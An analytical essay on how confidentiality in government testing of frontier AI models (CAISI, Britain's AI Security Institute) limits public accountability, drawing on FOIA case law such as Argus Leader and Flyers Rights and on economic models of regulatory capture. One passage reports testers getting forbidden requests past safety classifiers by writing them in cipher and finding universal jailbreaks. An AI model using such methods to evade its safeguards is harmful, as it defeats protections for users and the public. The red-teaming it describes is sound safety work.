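# Confidential Access to AI Labs and the Public Accountability of Government Overseers

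## What confidentiality buys overseers and what it costs the public

Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models before companies release them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, does this testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings.

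Suppose an evaluator there finds that an unreleased model can plan and carry out a break-in at a power company. The evaluator can tell the developer and government colleagues with the right clearances, but a reporter who asks what the tests found will get no answer. There may be no later report either, because in June 2026 the administration reportedly told the office to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

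An overseer, meaning a government body that tests, inspects or receives reports from AI developers, gets to see things that outsiders cannot, and in return it promises to keep them confidential. The public sees neither the model nor the findings, so it has to trust the overseer, with little evidence of whether the overseer is doing its job or has come to serve the companies it watches.

### Deep access, and models that never leave the company

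Deep access lets overseers see what outsiders cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for private assessors who would do similar work to government overseers, lists model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Deep access should also include a version of the model without its safeguards. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who meets a refusal learns little about what the model could do for somebody who got past it.

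Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Government testers found ways to get forbidden requests past the safeguards by writing them in cipher. They also found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their defences. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents this as evidence that openness towards overseers improves safety. It is decent evidence, though the accounts the paper cites are the companies' own.

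For a model on public sale, deep access adds to what anyone can find out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the ordinary sources of information: the launch, user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. A model that a company uses only internally produces none of these. It may also be riskier. Staff may run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let the model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Companies also use such models to build the next ones, so decisions about internal use affect what the public eventually gets, and when.

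Kwon and Casper compare AI oversight with the regulation of nuclear power and drugs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Most AI rules apply only when a product reaches the market, so the overseer may be the only outsider who knows anything about an internal model. If the overseer must stay silent, the public knows only what the company has chosen to announce.

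### Contract, classification and trade-secret law

Three bodies of rules can keep an evaluator quiet.

| Kind of secrecy | Who imposes it | Who can lift it | How long it lasts | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure terms in a contract | The company and the overseer, by agreement | Usually the company | As long as the contract provides | A lawsuit, and probably the loss of future access |
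| Classification | An official with authority to classify | That official, a successor or a superior | Usually up to 10 years, or up to 25 where the official sees a need; longer for some records | The clearance and perhaps the job; in serious cases, prosecution |
| Trade-secret law | The law itself, once the owner takes steps to keep valuable information secret | The owner | As long as the secret holds | A lawsuit; for a federal employee also a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal |

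Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically give outside assessors access to private information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work. This secrecy makes the contracts hard to study. When a contract keeps a finding private, outsiders usually cannot see the terms that require this.

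Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lists the subjects that officials may classify, and U.S. Right to Know (2023) posted a government sheet that reproduces the list. It includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. A report on what an AI model can do to a computer network easily fits both categories. The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This is a real protection on paper, but people without a clearance have almost no way to check whether officials comply. A non-disclosure contract need not include any such prohibition.

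A single test report can be covered by a confidentiality contract, trade secret protection and classification at once, and each restriction has to be lifted separately. A company that likes its result can waive the contract and give up the trade secret, but it cannot declassify anything. An overseer that wants to publish a finding unfavourable to the company may have to ask the company for two permissions, one under the contract and one for the trade secret.

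### What FOIA can reach

The main legal tool for challenging this secrecy is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). As published in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, it lets any person request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide, plus ten more in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester may appeal to the head of the agency and then sue. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency bears the burden of proof. The agency must release any parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones, and must normally mark how much it cut and under which exemption.

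FOIA covers only records that an agency holds. If an inspector reads a company's files on the company's premises and takes no copies, the public can request only the inspector's own notes.

Four of the nine exemptions matter most here. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or permits agencies to withhold. Exemption 5 covers memoranda within and between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain. In practice, this includes officials' deliberations before a decision, though the protection for deliberations ends after 25 years. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber office cited these three exemptions in October 2026 to withhold its unpublished framework for testing AI models.

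Exemption 4 protects companies by covering trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". Courts define "trade secret" narrowly, according to the *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, so most disputes are about whether information is "confidential".

For decades, courts applied a harm test to the word "confidential". In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in *National Parks* that business information was confidential if its release would substantially hurt the owner's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each grocery store took in food-stamp payments,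 and a grocers' trade group fought the release. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, relied on 1960s dictionaries to conclude that "confidential" meant private or secret. Under that definition, the owner must customarily keep the information private, and the government may also need to have given some assurance of privacy. The grocers met both conditions, so the Court left open whether the second is necessary. Because the law is unsettled, a Justice Department training presentation tells agencies to consider both.

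Justice Stephen Breyer, with two colleagues, wanted a third condition, genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, which embarrassment alone would not meet. He wrote that a tool for probing dealings between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". Nothing in the majority's reading seems to answer this objection. A company controls whether it keeps information private and an overseer controls whether it promises secrecy, so the two parties whose relationship the public wants to examine can together meet all the exemption's requirements. Congress had added a general rule in 2016 that an agency may withhold a record only if it foresees harm to a protected interest, or if some law prohibits release. Courts have not settled how much of the old harm test this rule restores.

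Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, objects that company filings can inform people about serious health and safety risks and about whether agencies are doing their oversight work. A rule based only on how the company treats a document does not account for that second use.

### The case for confidentiality

Defenders of secrecy argue that companies are more candid in private, that confidentiality keeps dangerous details from spreading and rivals from copying companies' work, and that reviews go faster when they don't have to produce a public document. If all of this is true, a well-informed overseer who stays silent protects people better than one who speaks publicly but is told nothing.

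Confidentiality helps overseers most by encouraging companies to be candid. A company that expects newspapers to report its failed tests may run fewer tests, write them up blandly, or keep the overseer away from the engineers who ran them. Gorsuch made a related point when he answered Breyer that private parties may need assurances before they will cooperate and supply information vital to the government's work. The D.C. Circuit had earlier adopted a version of this reasoning in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 After Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the court categorically protected information that a business volunteered and did not customarily disclose, but kept the harm test for information that the business had to provide.

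One objection to offering confidentiality in exchange for access is that governments can compel disclosure. Nuclear and drug regulators do not depend on goodwill, and a developer legally required to hand over its test results cannot demand confidentiality in return. Goodwill can also run out, as may be happening in Britain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the country's AI Security Institute.

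Compulsion has a limit too, because officials must specify whom they are asking and what they want. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before Congress, would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would already have to know which companies to investigate. A worried engineer can volunteer information that no official thought to request. So the premise looks strong for conversations and hunches, but weak for test results that a statute can list by name. Compulsion also does not make information public by itself. According to the American Society of Access Professionals (2022), *Argus Leader* overturned the distinction between voluntary and compelled submissions, so information that a company is forced to submit is eligible for the same secrecy as information it volunteers.

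The argument for keeping dangerous details confidential is hard to dispute in clear cases, such as a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard. But most of the danger comes from describing the method. A statement like "Testers got past the filter in March and the company fixed it in April" helps an attacker very little, and the public learns from it that someone looked for problems, found one and got it corrected. Even the bare news that a universal jailbreak exists may send people looking for it, which is a reason to delay publication, but only until the flaw is fixed.

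Charnock and colleagues give fair examples of how disclosure could help rivals copy a developer. How a developer divides its computing power between internal and public models would reveal its research strategy, and news of a fresh training run would alert competitors months early. They propose modest remedies, such as high-level summaries, normalised figures in place of raw ones, a short delay, and full details only for regulators or for assessors under non-disclosure terms. But trade secrets often come with information that is merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues also count it as a risk that disclosing an internal model's work with little human supervision could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. For everyone outside the company, that scrutiny is close to the purpose of disclosure, yet a promise of secrecy that the company helps to draft will probably cover such information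 too.

Speed is the weakest of the four reasons for confidentiality. Officials who need not negotiate each sentence with lawyers can begin sooner, and some windows before a release are short. But the parties can publish as long after the review as they like. Late publication still helps the public judge the overseer, because even a two-year-old file shows what the officials asked, what the company refused and what happened next. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, but that matters much more to someone deciding whether to use the model.

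### Accountability, capture and their lookalikes

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and attach consequences. An overseer is not accountable in this sense if it reports only to people with no power over it. It is also not accountable if a minister can dismiss its head at will but the head never has to explain the overseer's conduct. Secrecy removes the explanation, which leaves others no basis for judging that conduct or attaching consequences to it.

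An overseer is captured when it regularly serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. One lenient decision does not amount to capture. Capture can also happen without bribery. Officials may hope for a job at the company, fear that a harsh report will end their access, or have spent so long among its engineers that they have come to share the company's worries.

An overseer's decision in a company's favour can result from capture, incompetence, a lack of resources or honest agreement. Suppose an overseer clears a model that later helps someone break into a hospital's records. If the overseer's file shows that staff saw the weakness and a superior played it down, as had happened before with the same company, that is evidence of capture. If staff ran the wrong test and misread it, the problem is incompetence, and one would expect the overseer to hold up harmless models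 as well as clear dangerous ones. If staff knew which test to run but had only four people and nine days, the problem is resources, and a larger budget would help. If they ran the right test properly, the evidence at the time favoured the company, and a disinterested expert would also have cleared the model, then the overseer honestly agreed with the company and no remedy is needed.

Outsiders see only the word "cleared" for each of the four files. To tell the files apart, they would need to read some of what the overseer wrote while it was deciding.

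### Flyers Rights v. FAA

Outsiders sought that kind of record after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. On October 29, 2018, one of the planes crashed minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane, reviewed it for twenty months and let it fly again in November 2020. FlyersRights, a passengers' group, filed a FOIA request for the documents the agency had relied on. The FAA found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most of them under Exemption 4. FlyersRights sued, and six aviation safety experts filed a brief supporting it. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the FAA's refusal in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023).

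The background to the case counts against the candour premise. Most of the causes the FAA identified involved MCAS, a flight-control program. Boeing had assured the agency that MCAS could activate only in one unusual high-speed manoeuvre. An employee then realised that it could also activate at ordinary flight speeds, and Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that it did not correct the record. Pilots' manuals did not mention the software. Boeing misled the FAA even though a 2007 FAA order already barred the agency from releasing an applicant's proprietary data without the applicant's written permission.

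FlyersRights made four arguments. First, it said that the FAA and Boeing had promised openness. The head of the agency had spoken to Congress of "transparency", and Boeing's chief executive had promised the most open book the world had ever seen on the subject. The judges held that these general statements fell far short of an explicit promise to release the documents. Second, the group asked for four documents containing the FAA's own comments, which Boeing had not written. The judges replied that Exemption 4 still applies where an agency's comments would reveal what the company supplied, and two of the four stayed entirely secret. Third, the group argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance with safety rules had become a kind of secret law. The court disagreed, because the methods bound nobody but Boeing. Finally, FlyersRights said that the FAA could have cut out the sensitive parts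 and released the rest. The judges accepted the agency's answer that only meaningless fragments would remain, which a Boeing paralegal supported by swearing that even the tables of contents were a roadmap to the company's methods.

The court never weighed the public's interest in checking the repair. The trial judge had already rejected the claim that the documents' importance to the public was relevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). That may well be the right reading of the statute after *Argus Leader*. It also means that the exemption treats evidence that an airliner is safe the same way it treats a grocer's sales figures.

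The ruling on the agency's comments bears most directly on AI. An overseer's assessment of an unreleased model will contain much that the developer told it, and under this reasoning the overseer's own judgements can be withheld along with the developer's secrets. The reasoning applies less clearly to a score that government testers measured themselves, since no company supplied it, although a company could argue that the score reveals something about a design that it did supply.

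None of this proves that the FAA did its second review badly. The agency published a summary of its findings, and when its specialists disputed some of Boeing's objections to releasing material, Boeing withdrew those objections. Critics in Fierce Sensors' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes* say that the secrecy shields the agency's "incompetence", which is a different charge from capture. The withheld comments might have shown whether either charge was fair, since they contain the FAA engineers' responses to the documents Boeing submitted.

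## Why captured and effective overseers can look the same from outside

Without the secret file, outsiders often can't judge an overseer by what it publishes, because one that finds nothing publishes the same thing as one that hides what it finds. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with factories and public utilities in mind. Their models help to work out how much an outsider can learn from an overseer's silence.

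### Proof that an overseer can hide

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent on the principal's behalf. In one of its examples, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that parts arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

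If the owner could see every reward that passed between the three, the owner could pay the engineer the same wage regardless of what the engineer reported, and the engineer would have no reason to lie. But the worker may reward the engineer privately, most likely with favours instead of cash. The engineer then under-reports the faults, and the two share the gain. In the simplest case, the owner learns nothing from the engineer and would do just as well without one.

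Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to government in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). Congress is the principal, a monopoly is the agent, and a regulatory agency is the supervisor. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress does not, so a firm with cheap technology can pass for an expensive one and keep the difference. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing. A report that contains proof is therefore always true, while a report of "nothing found" may come from an honest agency or from one that the firm has rewarded for keeping quiet.

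The same steps apply to AI testing, with the public in place of Congress and a defect in place of low costs. An overseer tests an unreleased model and either obtains proof of a serious defect or does not. If it has proof, it can report it or say that it found nothing. The company has no reason to suppress proof that its model is safe, but it would pay to hide proof of a defect, which is the finding the public most needs.

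Two assumptions in the model matter for AI. One is that evidence is "hard", meaning that anyone who sees it can verify it. A log of a model breaking into a server is hard evidence, but much of safety assessment is expert judgement. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, found that a supervisor is still worth employing when nobody can verify the evidence, even though all three parties may collude. The other assumption is that the supervisor makes a deal only after searching. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a reward to stop looking. This is harder to catch, because the supervisor can truthfully report finding nothing, and the file contains no suppressed result for anyone to discover later.

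### The price of an honest report

Suppose that exposure of a defect would cost a company 10 units. The company will spend up to 10 to prevent it. But a favour is worth less to the overseer than it costs the company. Laffont and Tirole mention the legal risk, the overseer's sense of public service, and most people's preference for money over entertainment of the same value. If a favour is worth half what it costs, the overseer can gain at most 5 by hiding the defect.

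In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress prevents the deal by paying the agency enough extra for reporting proof that (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ. Here Φ is the firm's stake, s₁ and s₀ are the agency's income with and without reported proof, and 1 + λ is what the firm must spend to give the agency a benefit of 1. If the stake is 10 and λ is 1, the extra income must be at least 5.

Governments seldom pay inspectors by the finding, but they can punish concealment that later comes to light. The penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure must then reach 5. If there is a 10% chance that the hidden defect comes out, the penalty must be worth 50 to the official. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of 10 is enough. (These figures let the company keep its gain even if the truth emerges. If exposure costs it the 10 after all, hiding is worth less from the start, and the required penalties drop to 45 and 5.)

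Confidentiality lowers the chance of exposure. If sealed records cut that chance to 1%, the penalty in the first version has to reach 500, and a government that can do little more than dismiss an official probably can't impose a penalty that large. Requiring the files to be opened after some years may therefore do more to keep overseers honest than a harsher punishment.

Congress can also reduce what the firm stands to lose. Laffont and Tirole find that a legislature worried about collusion gives the regulated firm weaker incentives to cut costs, which makes the hidden information less valuable. The equivalent for AI might be a rule under which a bad finding delays a release by a month instead of blocking it. The company would then pay less for silence, but the rule would protect the public less. In the model's best arrangement, no favours change hands because Congress has already prevented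 them with rewards and softer rules. An investigator could therefore find no bribes even though the threat of capture had left the public with weaker rules and the expense of the rewards.

### What an outsider can infer from silence

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider sees only what an overseer publishes and initially thinks the overseer is equally likely to be effective or captured. Serious defects exist in 30% of the models under review. An effective overseer publishes 80% of these defects, and a captured one publishes 10%. The effective overseer therefore publishes an adverse finding in 24% of its reviews and is silent in the other 76%, while the captured one publishes in 3% and is silent in 97%.

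Starting from even odds, one silent review raises the probability of capture to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.76), or about 56%. Each further silent review multiplies the odds by the same ratio, roughly 1.28, so eight in a row raise the probability to about 88%. A published adverse finding is much stronger evidence, because an effective overseer is eight times as likely as a captured one to produce it. One such finding lowers the probability of capture from 50% to about 11%, or, after eight silent reviews, would lower it from 88% to about 47%.

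These results depend heavily on how often defects occur and on what the rules let an overseer publish.

| Assumptions | Probability of capture after one silent review | After eight silent reviews | After one published adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 56% | 88% | 11% |
| Serious defects in only 5% of reviews | 51% | 57% | 11% |
| A company veto cuts the effective overseer's share from 80% to 20% | 51% | 56% | 33% |
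| The rules forbid both kinds of overseer to publish | 50% | 50% | Cannot happen |

If the rules forbid all publication, both kinds of overseer are always silent, so any number of reviews leaves the odds even. A company veto makes silence almost as uninformative. The table assumes that the company doesn't veto the captured overseer's few findings, since it can presumably tolerate them. Eight silent reviews then provide about as much information as one would without the veto.

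If most models are safe, an effective overseer will seldom have anything to publish, so a long silence proves little about whether an overseer has been captured. To interpret that silence, an outsider would need to know how common serious defects are, and the overseer is often the only independent body in a position to know.

The calculation also treats each review as independent evidence. But the same few officials may examine successive versions of one model, and a single instruction from a superior could silence all eight reviews, in which case the eight silences would provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also considers only two kinds of overseer. An overseer with too few staff is quiet too, so part of the 88% should be assigned to underfunding.

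A captured overseer can also publish minor criticisms. If it does so in another 21% of its reviews, it publishes something in 24% of them, as often as the effective one. Readers who cannot tell a minor defect from a serious one are then back to even odds on whether the overseer is captured. It could also publish serious findings about small companies while protecting a large one, and its record would look respectable in any count that combines all companies.

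### How much proof a charge of capture needs

An 88% suspicion of capture would justify asking questions, but scholars of regulation require much more before they call an agency captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require that regulation repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This test is stricter than asking whose interests an overseer serves, because the industry must have intended the change.

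They ask three things of anyone who alleges capture. The accuser should state what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could disprove, and show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also give evidence that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

Much of the best-known evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would take the railroads' view more and more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, by a man with an interest in the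 matter. They also don't accept that an industry captured its regulator just because it benefited from a rule, since that can happen by mistake, by coincidence or because the rule was good for everyone. The case they find closest to a full demonstration is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled which airlines could fly where in the United States, but even there they doubt the evidence that the airlines caused the board's behaviour.

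Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict standard may lead scholars to miss real capture, and reply that careless accusations are currently far more common. That seems right for agencies that hold public hearings, but less convincing for an overseer that works in secret. Outsiders can say what the public interest requires of AI testing, but they need a run of past decisions to show a shift away from it, and letters, meeting notes and drafts to show intent. Non-disclosure terms and classification keep those records secret. An AI overseer's capture might therefore go unproved for as long as the records stay closed, and an honest overseer could not clear its name either. It makes sense to keep the strict standard for accusations of capture, but to require less evidence before demanding that an overseer open its records.

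Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government abolished or wholly replaced the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread. An AI overseer that took no action on half the problems it found but got companies to fix the rest would probably be weakly captured, and abolishing it would make matters worse.

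### Research on capture in AI governance

Research on AI has so far described routes by which companies could capture policy, which falls far short of the proof Carpenter and Moss ask for. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a route for industry influence, 13 named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research and nine named information management. These are informed opinions about how influence works, and a different panel might have ranked the routes differently. Information management, or control over what officials get to know, bears most directly on confidential testing.

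Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one form of capture, in which companies swamp officials with technical material. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. Business comments cited less evidence than other comments of equal length, the opposite of what swamping would produce, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone.

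The team could do the study because the comments are public, apart from 146 that it had to request under FOIA. Nobody can do the same count for what a developer's engineers tell government testers in a confidential meeting. A company with such access also has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats the danger of capture as a reason to avoid AI-specific laws. Dickinson argues that a few large technology companies gain a lot from shaping such laws while the burden on everyone else is spread thinly, so the companies write rules that protect them from competitors. Dickinson would rely instead on courts and on old general rules about fraud, contracts and negligence. This is a fair warning about rule-making, but it is a weaker objection to testing, because a lawsuit usually follows an injury, and examining an unreleased model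 is meant to find the defect before anyone gets hurt. The argument also assumes something close to strong capture, which would need to be proved.

### Leniency without favours

An overseer may go easy on companies without having received anything from them. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models officials who want to do a good job but also care what future employers and colleagues think of them. The company knows better than the public when an official has made a mistake. It complains loudly if the official was wrongly tough but keeps quiet if the official was wrongly generous. Able officials can still make tough decisions, since these usually turn out to be right. Less able officials sometimes choose generosity whatever the evidence suggests, because nobody will hear about that kind of mistake.

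Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, the commission ought to open a review and lower the utility's prices. If commissions are lenient because companies win officials over through long acquaintance, longer terms of office should mean fewer reviews. But if officials are lenient to protect their reputations, longer terms should mean more reviews, because the next job is further away and matters less to them.

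The data, which covered 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990, fit the reputation explanation better. Compared with five-year terms, six-year terms were associated with a yearly chance of review about six percentage points higher, and about 12 points higher where costs had fallen most. Electricity prices were also lower. In five states that changed their terms during the period, almost always by shortening them, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. With so few states, this comparison is only suggestive.

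Leaver estimates that an extra year in office saves each household about $20 a year. That assumes a household uses some 30,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly three times the normal American figure, so the real saving was probably smaller. The yearbooks Leaver used also often failed to record whether the commission or the company had asked for a review, so the study had to count both kinds. Even so, the result complicates the case for a common remedy, moving officials on quickly. Tirole's theory supports that remedy because it suggests that long relationships help supervisors and agents collude, but in Leaver's data shorter time in office went with softer regulation.

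In Leaver's model, officials lean towards generosity when outsiders learn about only one kind of mistake. The lean would disappear if outsiders learned about both kinds or neither. Confidential AI testing may well expose only one kind. A company whose release has been held up over a false alarm can complain to reporters, and an official bound by non-disclosure terms cannot answer. If the official wrongly clears an AI model, nobody outside hears of it until something goes wrong. Silencing the company as well would remove the pressure in Leaver's model, but only because the officials in it mean well to begin with. Outsiders would have no way to check whether real officials do.

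Publishing everything also carries a risk. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between showing observers what an expert did and showing them how it turned out. An expert who wants to look able, and whose choices are visible, has a reason to do what observers expect of an able expert, even when private knowledge points elsewhere. For example, if an evaluator suspects that a model behaves oddly in a rare setting, but critics will soon see which tests the evaluator picked, running the standard ones is safer for the evaluator's career. Publishing results does not create this pressure to be conventional. An AI overseer therefore has reason to publish findings and later failures promptly, and to release working papers only after some delay.

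### Signs that an outsider could use

Published adverse findings are the most obvious sign of an effective overseer, but trivial or selective findings can make that sign misleading. The reported amount of testing is a weaker sign still. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes weighting the hours that experts spend attacking a model by the testers' independence and level of access. An hour with the model's internals counts in full, and an hour through the ordinary public interface counts for a fifth. Mehta offers these weights as placeholders, but they illustrate how far a raw total can mislead, since a thousand hours through the public interface would count as two hundred.

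It may be more useful to ask whether companies changed their decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most informative measure is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, before anyone had to order a stop. Under its proposal, officials could classify the content of a decision record but never the fact that it exists, so outsiders could count the records. Companies could learn to game the number of changed decisions. A developer might propose a reckless release date so it can give way later, or credit the overseer with a change it had already planned. The number can also be low for a good reason, if companies expect a strict review and fix their models beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, giving the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

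Outsiders can learn from a list of the access that companies refused whether the overseer asked for anything difficult. An overseer that was never refused may have full legal powers, or may have asked only for what companies already offered. A long list of refusals is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a determined overseer or from a weak one that companies feel free to refuse.

Staff who leave for the industry attract the most suspicion. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a company might prefer to offer a job instead of a bribe. Everyone can see the job, so officials still in office learn that the company rewards leniency. On that account, moves to industry are a real warning sign. But AI companies also hire testers for their skill, and Laffont and Tirole note that bans on such moves have serious drawbacks where expertise is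 scarce. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually better to decide whether officials may move based on what they reported. Because the reports are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the people who left wrote the lenient ones.

Some of the best evidence comes from records that governments release after a failure, as the Federal Reserve did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. They show what officials knew and when. But hindsight makes any ignored warning look decisive, and careful overseers have failures too. The sample is also skewed, because leniency that happens to do no harm never leads to an inquiry.

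When two overseers examine the same model and disagree, one of them may have missed or buried something. Or they may have tested different versions, in different months, with different access or different ideas of what counts as serious. Agreement is reassuring only if the overseers worked separately. If both relied on test results the developer supplied, the second opinion adds very little to the first.

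### Letting a public-interest group read the file

Most of these signs would be far more useful to someone who could compare them with the overseer's records. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) proposes giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue the company. The general public would still not see the records, but someone who works for neither the government nor the company would.

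The earlier arithmetic shows why this could help. Suppose an official who hides a defect faces an expected penalty of 3. The company must provide favours worth at least 3 to the official, which cost it 6, and hiding the defect saves it 10, so the deal goes ahead. Now suppose a group has the same file and would lose 3 in trust among its members by staying quiet. The company must spend another 6 to keep the group silent, which brings the total to 12, more than the 10 it would save.

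The company may capture the group as well, perhaps through donations or gradual friendship. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete to replace one that has become too lenient. Such competition is harder to arrange when the work is secret, because a rival cannot show that the current group overlooked something in a file the rival has never read. Giving rivals access to the file would also make a leak more likely, which matters a great deal if the file explains how to defeat a model's safeguards.

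In Laffont and Tirole's 1988 model, a polluting firm and the environmentalists who want it to produce less can both gain when an agency hides information from Congress. When Congress doesn't know the firm's true costs, it settles for lower output from a firm that looks expensive to run. The environmentalists therefore gain if the agency hides proof that costs are high, while the firm gains if the agency hides proof that they are low. The paper calls these opponents "objective accomplices" in keeping Congress uninformed. The result depends on the assumption that nobody can shut the firm down, and Laffont and Tirole allow that groups which bring in information and check the agency can improve matters. Their 1989 companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, examines how limits on a regulator's powers affect the supervision that such watchdogs provide.

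An AI group that wanted all frontier development to stop would have little reason to publicise proof that a particular model was safe, just as the developer would have little reason to publicise proof that it was dangerous. A government would do better to show the file to a group that loses credibility both when it raises a false alarm and when it misses a defect. That group could then say publicly whether it agreed with the overseer's conclusion, without revealing the details.

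## The United States: an unpublished testing framework

The US government wrote rules for federal AI testing in the summer of 2026. A public-interest group has gone to court to obtain the rules but has not seen them yet. That summer, the government also forced one company to withdraw two models and got another to limit the release of a third. It published very little about how it reached these decisions.

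### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

CAISI has testing agreements with five frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic began working with the office under President Biden, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, when NIST also announced that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called these moves a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

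The voluntary agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST's announcement describes the agreements in general terms but does not reproduce them. It gives a total of more than 40 evaluations without a breakdown by company. It also does not disclose which models did badly, what access, if any, companies refused, or whether anyone delayed a release. That same month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

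The claim that CAISI then stopped publishing comes from a single newspaper article. On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. CAISI was expected to go on testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the *Journal*'s article. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the *Journal* only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

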